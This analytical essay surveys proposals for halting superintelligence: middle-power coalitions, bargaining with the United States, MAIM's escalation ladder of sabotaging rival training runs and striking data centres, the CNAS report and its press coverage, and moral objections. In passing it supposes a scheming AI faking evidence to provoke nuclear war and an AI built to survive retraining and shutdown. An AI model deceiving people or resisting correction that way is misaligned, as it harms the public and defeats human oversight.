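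The author rejects the objection that this amounts to threatening allies, calling it a warning because Europe would be asking for safety and offering cooperation, and adds that it names no particular country. But only a couple of countries could cross these thresholds soon, and officials in Washington would know which ones. The author is more candid about relations with the United States, saying they would already have broken down by the time of a strike. The author also admits being unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

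The idea of pressing other states into arrangements that also benefit them appeared earlier in *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay about the choices great powers face in an AI-driven transition. The idea is harder to apply to middle powers, because they are much weaker than the states they would be pressing.

### Facing a stronger, nuclear-armed state

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the group behind the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, argues that no middle power can reliably deter a superpower from joining an AI race. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but any nuclear red line they drew would be "both hazy and terminal", and the deterrence "exceedingly shaky". The line would be hazy because AI research becomes dangerous gradually, with no single event that everyone can see, and terminal because a nuclear threat can't start small and grow, as sanctions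 can.

Their 2025 agreement is partly an attempt to fix this by adding smaller steps that many countries take together. Amadori goes further in his online comments. He suggests that severe economic measures could slow the superpowers' projects while middle powers prepared military deterrence, and he thinks this has a good chance of working. He may be right that a coalition would do better than one country, but its members would have to agree on when to act, and the red line would still be unclear.

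The European plan addresses the fear of nuclear retaliation in more detail. It argues that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia for years without a nuclear response partly because the strikes don't threaten the Russian state's existence and partly because Russia would lose its partners if it broke the nuclear taboo. The plan argues that the United States would face similar consequences and would also have to consider France's nuclear arsenal, which it claims could kill about a fifth of the American population.

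The comparison with Ukraine shows that missile strikes on a nuclear power's territory don't automatically lead to nuclear war, but it gives less reason to think France would escape other forms of retaliation. Russia was already using nearly all its conventional strength against Ukraine, so Ukraine had little more to lose by striking back, while France would be starting a new conflict. The United States could respond with conventional weapons, cut off trade or end its military support for Europe, and French nuclear weapons would deter none of these unless France was ready to use them first.

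European governments would also have to know when to act. The author expects France to be well informed, at least until AI fully automates AI research, because French engineers work in the leading AI companies. But the author doubts that France would apply pressure before AI was doing a substantial share of that research. France would then have a fairly short period in which it was both alarmed enough to act and informed enough to know what it was acting against. The author thinks there would be more time than that, because the United States might need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. If so, gathering intelligence quickly would be less urgent, but the case for confronting the United States early would also be weaker.

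### Picking off the members

A critic whom Amadori answered online pointed out that the United States has many ways to press middle powers one at a time. The agreement relies on members sharing the burden of retaliation, but the United States chooses whom to punish. It could put tariffs on one member and offer another cheap access to its best AI.

Amadori called this a good point and said the group hadn't had time to deal with it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. He also argued that the coalition needs members who really believe in the danger. A leader who joined for lesser reasons might be easy to tempt away, but it would be hard to bribe one who thought that even the best outcome of ASI would end his country's independence.

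Trade penalties for leaving might hold the coalition together at first, but they would weaken as it shrank. The first country to leave would lose its trade with all the other members, while the fifth would lose less. A government that expected the rest to leave would want to leave early. The coalition could lose twenty small economies and still cut off the supply of advanced chips, but losing the Netherlands or Taiwan would remove much of its leverage. Taiwan relies on American support against China, so the United States could put enormous pressure on it.

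In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that these problems are fatal. He describes the Conjecture and ControlAI plan as a threat to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure. He says it offers no way to de-escalate and that any member that defected would be richly rewarded. He calls the paper proposing it admirably honest because he thinks it shows what middle powers would have to do to control AI development abroad, and he concludes that they should stop trying.

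He also believes the proposal does harm even if nobody adopts it. Middle-power governments would see a movement that wanted them to use their limited influence on a global mission, and Americans would see foreigners trying to regulate the US economy by bypassing American voters. Governments would then be less willing to listen to AI safety advocates on other matters.

ControlAI's founder has since made a more conventional appeal. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* calls on the United States to ban it at home and work with other countries on an agreement. This approach avoids a confrontation with the United States, but it leaves open what to do if the United States refuses, which is the problem the middle-power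 coalition was supposed to solve.

### A leader who thinks ASI is close

Sanctions work by making an action cost more than it is worth. The same critic objected that American or Chinese leaders who thought ASI was two to five years away would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. Amadori found this reasonable and said this was why the agreement includes a right of self-defence.

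That is a large concession, because the coalition's economic tools, which middle powers are best equipped to use, would be least effective when the danger is greatest. The coalition would be left with force, where the superpowers are furthest ahead.

Economic pressure could still slow a project without changing a leader's mind. A superpower would struggle to replace its chips if Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea stopped supplying it. But *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that this leverage will be short-lived, because superpowers will build domestic supply chains within a few years. An embargo would also leave existing chips running, and American companies own most of the world's AI compute. An embargo would probably do more to prevent a project planned for several years ahead than to stop one already under way.

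All of this favours acting early, but that is also when governments have the least evidence that ASI is coming and the most to lose by cutting off trade.

### Weapons of mass destruction

A middle power might also decide to act alone by developing highly destructive weapons that would launch automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. This could cost less than building a competitive AI industry, and the country wouldn't need anyone else's agreement or have to give up some sovereignty, as joining a coalition would require. The option would appeal most to a country that feared domination more than extinction, because the weapons might protect it from a conqueror but would do nothing to control a runaway AI.

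The European plan recommends that France consider adding land-based missiles to its nuclear forces, perhaps on mobile launchers stationed in other willing countries, so that an enemy couldn't use advanced AI to find and destroy them all. The purpose is to preserve an existing deterrent, and the plan argues that governments afraid of losing theirs might adopt more dangerous launch policies. That is a fair argument for France and Britain, but a country without nuclear weapons could conclude from it that influence over AI belongs to states that have them.

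### Bargaining with the United States instead

Others think middle powers should use their leverage to get a better deal. In *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, Davidson argues that countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should help the United States and insist on continued access to the best AI in return. He expects American companies to build superintelligence, and he imagines a future in which the United States produces 99% of the world's output, but he also thinks it needs allies to beat China.

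In a longer version, published in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, Davidson explains why access might be enough. AI creates economic value when people combine it with factories, expert knowledge, customers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain could go to the owners of those assets. Middle powers could strengthen their position by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and using so much AI that cutting them off would hurt the sellers. They would also need an alternative, and Davidson sees only China. They would have to be willing to sell China their chips and chip-making machines if Washington refused them access.

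This plan also includes a threat to data centres. Davidson worries that once the United States had superintelligence, it might no longer need its allies and could break the deal. He therefore suggests that at a late stage allies demand "kill switches", which would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew their access. Unlike the coalition plans, this would require American consent in advance, and the allies would aim to protect their share of AI rather than to stop it.

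If middle powers ran out of access and bargaining power, Davidson would have them demand a slowdown and demand that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to crush other countries. He thinks the United States might accept the second demand because conquering its allies isn't an important goal for it. He also raises two objections. The refusal would be a real guarantee only if it survived every attempt to retrain, switch off or replace the AI, so Americans would have to hand over military power to a machine permanently. Other countries would also find the guarantee very hard to check.

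Bargaining requires much less of a government than the coalition plans do. It can start now, and it leaves a country better off even if superintelligence never arrives. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the London think tank Chatham House, gives the United Arab Emirates as an example. The UAE used its money, energy and location to get American data centres and access to advanced models, and Chatham House calls it a valued partner rather than a vassal. Other versions are more cautious. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI could leave countries sovereign in name only, and recommends that middle powers make binding commitments to buy from one another's technology companies. Leicht wants middle powers to focus on defending themselves against AI misuse and protecting their economies.

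Which advice is better depends mostly on what a government fears. If American AI will do what Americans want, the main problem is how much they will share, and bargaining addresses that. If nobody can control superintelligence, a country that sends chips to the United States in exchange for access is helping to build a system that will kill its own people. Bargaining is also easier to do alone. A reader of Davidson's post asked whether middle powers with very different amounts of compute would stay together or make separate deals with Washington, and the UAE has already made its own. Each deal makes a later coalition harder to form, because a country whose economy runs on American AI has more to lose from an embargo against the United States.

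## Threats and strikes by a single rival state

The United States and China each have the spies, hackers and missiles to damage the other's data centres without help. Middle powers, by contrast, need partners before they can threaten an American or Chinese AI project.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known account of where threats and strikes by a single rival state lead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI and has since moved to Meta. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) took up a narrower question, what the United States should do if China seems about to reach AGI first, and some news sites said he wanted to bomb China.

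### Why rivals would sabotage each other

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government to wreck a rival's superintelligence project rather than wait to see whether the system escapes control or obeys its owners, because either outcome would threaten that government's survival. If every contender knows this, none can count on finishing a bid for dominance.

They describe two degrees of dominance. A state might gain a weapon that lets it subdue its enemies but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once. Or it might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, which would also cancel nuclear deterrence. This might come from an AI that could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or from a missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to act while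 it still has one.

A rival state may also have little time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working together, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think a full-speed attempt would probably end in loss of control, and they worry that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of that if the alternative was losing to a rival. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

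Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM as a description as much as a proposal. They argue that sabotage is fairly easy, so the superpowers are already in this position and no treaty is needed to create it. But they are inconsistent about whether it already exists. In their abstract MAIM "already describes" the situation, in their executive summary the powers are "already approaching" it, and in their introduction it "could emerge". They also write that states must collectively recognise the situation before it can have a stabilising effect.

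Each side could quite plausibly wreck the other's projects today. Whether each would do so, and whether both know this, depends on decisions that no government has announced. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These examples show that fear of a rising rival leads people to consider attacking it, but they don't settle whether a state would do so, because the United States carried out neither attack.

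### The plans MAIM is meant to replace

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development. They argue that militaries want the abilities that are supposed to trigger the pause, such as hacking, and that nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. They expect states to break any such treaty unless it is backed by a threat of force. This is a good argument against a pause that relies on trust, but a weaker one against MIRI's agreement, which came out eight months later and includes inspectors and a clause on force.

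Hendrycks and colleagues are just as critical of a plan to win the race outright, the Manhattan Project for superintelligence suggested by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. They picture a compound in the American desert, visible from space and open to attack, where many of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They don't believe China would wait for the project to succeed without responding.

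In one scenario in *Superintelligence Strategy*, nobody sabotages the American project, and it keeps control of its AI but never reaches superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. MAIM is therefore a warning to the United States as well as to China, and an American government that accepted it would have to give up pursuing its own AI monopoly.

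### The escalation ladder

The lowest rung of the escalation ladder is spying by intelligence agencies on a rival's developers to learn what they are building. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet. If sabotage isn't enough, a state can launch overt cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply. The next rung is physical strikes on data centres or power plants. The top rung, which Hendrycks and colleagues call broader hostilities, is attacking many data centres at once or threatening things unrelated to AI.

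Strikes are thus the second-to-last step on the escalation ladder, and the last one aimed at a particular AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "likely unnecessary". They expect cyberattacks to be enough if sabotage is needed at all, and they want the threat of sabotage to remove the need to carry it out.

Strikes still have a use in the theory even if nobody carries one out. A developer could, in principle, remove spies and lock out hackers, but missiles would be much harder to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no current defence protects an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and a later tenfold expansion would be close to impossible. Insiders and hackers could still compromise the facility,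 and rivals would have years to interfere during construction.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), of the American think tank RAND, look at the same Cold War history and recommend nearly the opposite. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should make its AI sector more resilient, both to deter conflict and to protect its technological progress.

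Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable to attack, and they suggest formal understandings against fortifying them. They argue that a state that buried its data centres would look as if it meant to finish a bid for dominance, and that even a rumour of digging could alarm its rivals. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

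Nuclear strategy offers a precedent both for leaving data centres exposed and for protecting them. The nuclear powers left their cities exposed but hid their missiles in submarines and hardened silos. Keeping an AI project exposed makes sense if it is mainly an attempt to overturn the balance of power, while protecting it makes sense if it is mainly infrastructure that a country depends on. But one data centre can be both, and it may also come under attack in a war over something else. *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, predicts that the huge new campuses will become high-value targets.

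### Keeping the ladder stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments will have to work to keep MAIM stable. They want governments to explain the escalation ladder to one another, so that a state that suffers a cyberattack on a training run doesn't mistake it for the start of a general war. They want more and better cyber options, so that leaders don't have to choose between firing missiles and doing nothing. They also want to stop chip smuggling, because the threat works only on governments that weigh consequences, and a rogue regime or extremist group with a large stock of chips might not.

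Covert sabotage is hard to combine with clear communication. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which gives saboteurs cover, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it limits the diplomatic consequences. But while hidden sabotage can delay a project, it can deter the next one only if the target government at least suspects sabotage rather than blaming a software bug.

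Another proposal is to build large data centres in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack wouldn't endanger a city. Developers haven't generally chosen sites with this in mind, and Colossus 2, for example, is in Memphis.

The hardest problem is telling a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want states to attack data centres that merely run chatbots for customers. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so it needn't rely on spies alone. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft observe their territory from the air. They also suggest, though they call the idea speculative, that an AI system could inspect a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was keeping to the agreed limits, whereas a human inspector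 might learn secrets and leak them.

MAIM would require a lot of cooperation, although it is supposed to work "without lengthy treaty negotiations". States would have to negotiate understandings about fortification, a shared view of the escalation ladder, access for inspectors and perhaps joint off-switches. The inspections would resemble those MIRI proposes, except that under MAIM a state agrees to them to protect its own project from sabotage, and it can keep the project if its rivals are satisfied.

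Satisfying every rival may be hard, because a state must expect sabotage if any capable rival thinks its project poses an unacceptable risk. In practice, the most nervous government sets the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues class preparing cyberattacks as a well-defined technical problem, but choosing thresholds as a "wicked" problem, one with no clear definition or final solution. Critics of MAIM doubt that a threat with such an uncertain trigger would deter anyone.

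### A Chinese breakthrough

Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI exists or is about to, and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. The paper covers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, or both have it.

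According to press accounts of the report, the United States currently leads by some months, but China could take the lead through what TechRadar quotes as a "surprise technological breakthrough". Washington would then have to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and, as the most dangerous option, military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. These could include preventive strikes before China had AGI. American agencies would have to decide what to attack and how, and weigh the risk that the attack would lead to a general war.

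Stokes spoke about the report at an online event on 3 September. He wanted the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify such actions. He compared this to the early nuclear age, when policymakers learned about the weapons and worked backwards from the science to the policy.

CNAS's summary of the report lists milder recommendations. Besides the scenario exercise on stopping China, they include tracking the inputs to AGI, setting up channels to discuss it with allies and with China, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. According to press accounts, Stokes thinks China's record of alleged theft would justify this, though he notes that for decades American intelligence hasn't been organised to collect technological secrets.

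Much of his analysis weakens the case for a strike. A state that had AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. AGI isn't the guiding aim of China's AI community in the way it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. AGI might also arrive gradually, with no moment that outsiders could observe. A president who can't tell when China is about to reach AGI, or how much it would gain, has a poor reason to risk a nuclear war. A scenario exercise could well show that there is no good time to attack.

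### What Stokes proposed and what the headlines made of it

The day before the event, CNAS (2026) described the report, in a round-up of its work on China and AI, as a study of how AGI would affect the two countries' rivalry. Most readers probably learned of it through press coverage such as TechRadar's, whose headline began "Bomb Chinese data centers" and attributed this to a former Obama official. The technology site Futurism used a more careful headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), but the article's opening line says Stokes wants to bomb the data centres "to smithereens".

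Both articles quote Stokes on an attempt to "sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", but Wilkins writes that the United States *could* try this, while TechRadar writes that Stokes says it *should*. Stokes refers to a "laggard state" and a "leading state", so he seems to be analysing what any country might do from behind. China is currently behind, so the passage would describe Chinese sabotage of American AI. Both articles also say that Stokes assumes or suggests AGI is inevitable, but he explicitly declines to judge whether it will emerge.

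Wilkins also wrongly joins two statements by Stokes. He quotes Stokes as writing that bombing would cross a threshold not yet crossed in US-China relations, and then as adding that "trying to think through the particulars of that will be especially important". Stokes said the second sentence aloud at the September event, about the intelligence that agencies would need. After the sentence about bombing, it reads as a call to plan the bombing.

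One reader wrote in an online discussion that the quotations weren't in the report, and neither were words such as "bombing" and "espionage". That is true of the executive summary, recommendations and introduction, the parts CNAS puts on the report's web page. But the quotations may come from the body of the report, and accounts of the September event also describe Stokes discussing military options, so the press didn't necessarily invent them. None of the words attributed to him recommend a strike. The safest conclusion is that he asked the government to study strikes as one of several possibilities and warned that they would be very dangerous.

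Some coverage still says that CNAS proposed strikes. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). Its machine-written summary states that no incident has occurred, and the page carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views. A Chinese news portal used the same verb in its headline, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), roughly "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres", but its own description of the article says that CNAS openly *discussed* strikes.

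A think tank that asks the Pentagon to prepare for an option still makes that option more likely, even if it doesn't recommend using it. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, said that attacking data centres over how China might use them in future would be the height of recklessness and could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. His objection applies whether or not Stokes recommended a strike.

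### The response in Chinese state media

*Military strikes on China's data centers?* is a commentary in the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. It calls talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and says China will not let "this fantasy" succeed, but it doesn't specify what China would do.

Global Times is particularly interested in CNAS's links to the US government. Kurt Campbell, who co-founded the think tank in 2007, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and Stokes has worked there too. The newspaper argues that ideas like Stokes's could follow the same route into official policy, and it takes his remark about working backwards from science to policy as an admission that he wants this. That reads too much into the remark, but people do move between CNAS and the government, and a foreign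 official trying to guess American intentions would be foolish to ignore the think tank's work.

The newspaper also objects to the precedent. If one country may label another's supercomputers a strategic threat, it can do the same to chip factories, power grids and communications hubs, and the newspaper expects the global digital order to collapse as a result. It recommends more open international cooperation on AI instead.

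An angry newspaper column is weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks, and the affair didn't prevent diplomacy. Later the same month the Chinese and American governments agreed to hold talks on AI. But the affair shows a difficulty for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss their escalation ladders openly so that nobody misreads an attack. An American think tank discussed one step on such a ladder, with warnings, and a major Chinese newspaper presented the discussion as evidence that the American side was turning to force. A government that published its own ladder could expect a stronger reaction.

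### Denying a rival or halting everyone

MIRI's proposed agreement would stop all countries from building superintelligence, including the ones that enforce it, whereas a state acting alone can stop its rival and keep building its own.

Stokes recommends that the United States be ready to steal AGI from China, which makes sense if AGI is an advantage that China shouldn't have to itself. Someone with that view might destroy a Chinese data centre and still be glad to have its contents. Theft would make no sense to someone at MIRI who is considering a superintelligence and wants nobody to have it, because a stolen copy would be as deadly as the original.

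Hendrycks and colleagues are somewhere in between. They share much of MIRI's fear of losing control, and they hope that a stalemate would postpone superintelligence. But they don't want the stalemate to last for decades, and they want states to keep competing in the meantime by making their own AI chips and adopting AI weapons. A country could keep developing AI as long as it didn't make a bid for dominance. This is much less restrictive than MIRI's limits on training, and a government that doubts the danger would have to give up much less.

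The effect of a strike also depends on which country carries it out. If the country that is behind disables the leader's project, it restores something like a balance, whereas a leader that disables its rival's project moves closer to the monopoly that MAIM is supposed to prevent. In Stokes's scenario China has pulled ahead, so an American strike would at first be balancing. But if the American project then continued, the United States would soon be ahead, and by MAIM's reasoning China would have grounds to attack it.

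## The case against calling for strikes

Many readers of these proposals think nobody should have made them. Some object to the strikes themselves, and others mainly to discussing them publicly. The dispute began with Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, more than two years before MIRI published a treaty, and people still argue about what a few sentences in the article meant.

### The reaction to the *Time* article

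The investor Marc Andreessen and others on Twitter described the article as a call for violence. VICE's hostile news story *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* claimed that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten to "nuke" countries that kept working on the technology. He had meant conventional strikes, but his line about risking a nuclear exchange was easy to misread, and even some readers on forums friendly to him misunderstood it.

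A more careful attack came from the effective altruism community, where many share Yudkowsky's worries about AI. In an essay against nuclear brinkmanship, one critic imagined Xi Jinping giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or face air strikes on data centres in Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1%. Americans would suspect a bluff and expect more ultimatums if they gave in, and they would probably speed up their research and hide data centres. A treaty would put more countries behind the threat, but a nuclear power that refused to sign would react in much the same way.

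Yudkowsky answered the charge that he was calling for violence by saying that every law ultimately rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail and the police may shoot those who try to escape. He said he had learned from George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein to acknowledge that force openly, so that opponents could argue that his policy didn't justify it. He added that "violence" in ordinary speech usually means unlawful force, and that nobody calls a proposal for a new tax a call for violence.

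The argument resumed in April 2026, after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira debated John Alioto, an AI engineer. Shapira accepts that an air strike is violence, but denies that a policy is a call for violence just because it includes an air strike in the unlikely case that someone breaks an international treaty. Alioto replied that Shapira was misdescribing the article.

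Alioto is right about the text, because the article refers to a country "outside the agreement", which can't break a treaty it never joined. Shapira's comparison with ordinary law enforcement works for countries that joined the treaty, but not for the case Yudkowsky wrote about. Still, "a call for violence" is an exaggeration, because it suggests a mob or a lone bomber. Critics have enough to object to in what Yudkowsky did ask for, which was that governments be willing to use military force.

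### Doubts about superintelligence itself

To anyone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, a strike would kill people and risk a war for nothing. A VICE writer took this view in 2023, calling the AI systems of the day "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. The writer complained that Yudkowsky was inventing a monster and demanding that world leaders fear it too. Nuclear weapons already exist, the writer argued, and so do the harms of ordinary AI, such as facial recognition errors that have put innocent Black people in jail.

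Shapira puts the chance that AI ends or ruins the human future by 2050 at around 50%, though he often gives a range of 10% to 90%. Alioto says Shapira can't justify any such figure. Alioto accepts that strikes might follow logically if doom were nearly certain, but argues that anything follows from a false assumption.

The sceptics' arguments that relied on AI being weak have become less convincing. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, points to Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that can find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser, which makes it hard to dismiss as a parrot. But this ability doesn't show that a much smarter model would escape control and kill everyone, so the disagreement has moved from whether machines can become very capable to whether people could control them.

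### Killing people now to prevent a possible disaster

A strike on a working data centre would probably kill some of the people in it, while the disaster the attacker wanted to prevent might never have happened. Philosophers have long debated this problem under the heading of preventive war.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer allows a state to strike first only when it faces what he calls a sufficient threat. The enemy must clearly intend harm and be actively preparing for it, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. Fear of what a growing rival might do isn't enough. In *Preventive War* (2004), the legal philosopher David Luban argues that a rule permitting every state to attack preventively would lead to far too many wars, because governments misjudge distant threats and each rival would have grounds to attack the other. He makes an exception for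 rogue states, meaning those with a violent ideology, a record of violence and growing means to act on that ideology.

Superintelligence fits Walzer's test badly because its developers may have no intent to do harm. They may sincerely want to cure diseases and, on Yudkowsky's view, still kill everyone. Defenders of strikes can fairly say that Walzer was writing about dangers from hostile people, and that an accident can be just as deadly. They can also make a strong case that his condition about waiting is met, because by the time an uncontrollable ASI is unmistakable, it may be too late to stop. Luban's argument is harder for them to answer because it concerns what happens when many fallible governments use the same permission, and showing that one of them might be right doesn't address that.

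Critics in the effective altruism community distrust arguments for strikes that multiply the number of possible deaths by their probability. When the possible loss is so large, they argue, almost any guess about its probability will justify the bombing, so the calculation cannot separate good cases from bad ones. Suppose ASI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a particular illegal training run has a 1% chance of producing ASI. The run then has a one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people, or eight million deaths on average. If a strike would kill fifty people and start no war, the calculation strongly favours it, and would still favour it if the odds were a thousand times smaller.

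The critic of brinkmanship also argued that the probability of disaster depends on how people respond to the risk. Governments that feared AI enough to risk a war could instead reduce the danger by spending billions or even trillions on making it safe. This is a good argument about the world as a whole, but it is weaker for a single reckless project, whose developers might ignore the safety research everyone else had paid for. Somebody would also have to enforce the ban while the research went on.

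### Bombing countries that never agreed

The critic of brinkmanship imagined Uganda trying to build an AI for medical discoveries, to cure a disease that was killing its people. Foreign governments would order it to stop because of a treaty it had never signed, then bomb it if it refused. The critic thought this would be wrong even if those governments offered compensation. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a repost of the *Time* article, knew of no treaty that allows force against a non-party that hasn't attacked anyone.

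Yudkowsky answers that the people a project endangers haven't agreed to it either. If a product can hurt only customers who know the risk, he would leave the decision to them and the company. If it can hurt bystanders, as cigarette smoke can, he would let cities and countries set their own rules. He thinks ASI could kill people on the other side of the planet, and so should be governed by treaties.

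If he is right about ASI, this reply is convincing, because Uganda's right to govern itself doesn't include a right to kill everyone else. The Ugandan government would presumably say that its medical AI wasn't going to kill anyone. The dispute is then about who decides whether the danger is real. Under MIRI's treaty, that would mostly be the United States and China, though they would at least have halted their own projects first.

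Readers of the *Time* article asked its supporters whether they would support bombing an American data centre if China and Russia signed and the United States refused. Some said yes, including at least one American. Another compared the situation to an American laboratory developing a virus with a 100% fatality rate and claiming that it would infect only terrorists. These answers are consistent, and they show that support for strikes needn't be disguised nationalism. But the governments that would carry out the strikes are unlikely to be so even-handed.

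### An excuse to attack rivals

Once data centres count as a threat to humanity, a government can use that threat as a pretext to strike a rival it already wants to weaken. *Global Times* raised this fear after the CNAS report, and the history of preventive war gives it some support. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

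One critic of brinkmanship worried that a scheming AI that wanted a nuclear war could provoke human governments into starting one by spreading false evidence of secret chip clusters in Russia. A human intelligence agency could do the same. The accused government would find it hard to prove its innocence without opening its most sensitive buildings to its rivals.

More buildings could also come to be seen as threats. Yudkowsky's training limit would fall over time, so a building that was harmless one year might count as a threat a few years later. A reader who disagreed with his 2026 essay expects developers to get around chip controls by training on tens of thousands of ordinary servers in many places. If that worked, almost any server farm could come under suspicion. Another reader replied that training needs fast connections between chips, and that a cluster big enough to matter would still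 be easy to detect.

MIRI can defend its treaty by pointing out that it sets a public numerical threshold for forbidden training runs and bans the use of force as a pretext for conquest. A second defence is that governments will come to see data centres as threats whether or not anyone proposes strikes. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise think that China or Russia might attack American data centres and chip factories to stop a US project. In that case, an agreed limit would be better than each government's private suspicions. This is a decent argument for a treaty with clear rules, but it doesn't support the European plan or MAIM, whose thresholds are unclear. Even under MIRI's clear threshold, each state would still have to judge the evidence for itself.

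### Private violence

Prosecutors say that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old Texan, Daniel Moreno-Gama, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. According to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), he had warned in writing of "impending extinction", and his lawyer said he was going through a mental health crisis. In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

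Critics quickly blamed people who warn about AI for the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quoted in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), said that when Yudkowsky and others keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone turns to extreme action. Garry's List, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the attack the predictable result of an ideology and claimed that Moreno-Gama had held six roles in PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. PauseAI condemned the attack and disputed this account. According to its statement in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server and done nothing else with the group.

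The published evidence links the attack to a fear of extinction, but apparently not to proposals for state strikes. Weiss-Blatt's complaint would also apply to someone who warned of extinction and opposed every strike. Some violence doesn't seem to involve superintelligence. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes an attack four days earlier in which someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The article warns against treating scepticism about AI as a sign of extremism, which would probably make violence more likely.

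Alioto argues that talk of air strikes, with no exceptions for allies or for the people inside the buildings, makes violence seem acceptable, though he doesn't hold speakers responsible for other people's crimes. He also thinks such talk stops people from listening. He would rather AI campaigners copied Carl Sagan, the astronomer who argued publicly against nuclear weapons, than the Weather Underground, the American radicals who planted bombs.

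Yudkowsky replies that lawful force is predictable and avoidable because it comes from a few sources whose rules people can learn and obey. Private violence, he argues, is frightening because nobody can know where it will come from. He wants Altman to be subject to a law against building superintelligence and to have nothing else to fear.

Yudkowsky also argues that private violence wouldn't work. If someone killed an AI executive, the company would appoint another. If one company closed, its researchers would find other jobs and Nvidia would sell its chips to someone else. Stopping 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, he says, because everyone would still die slightly later. Only a ban that applies everywhere could help, and no individual can impose one. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that campaigners can compete with companies and governments in an argument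 but would lose a physical fight. Yudkowsky also cites evidence that nonviolent movements succeed more often, though some of his readers think historians tend to forget the violence of movements that won.

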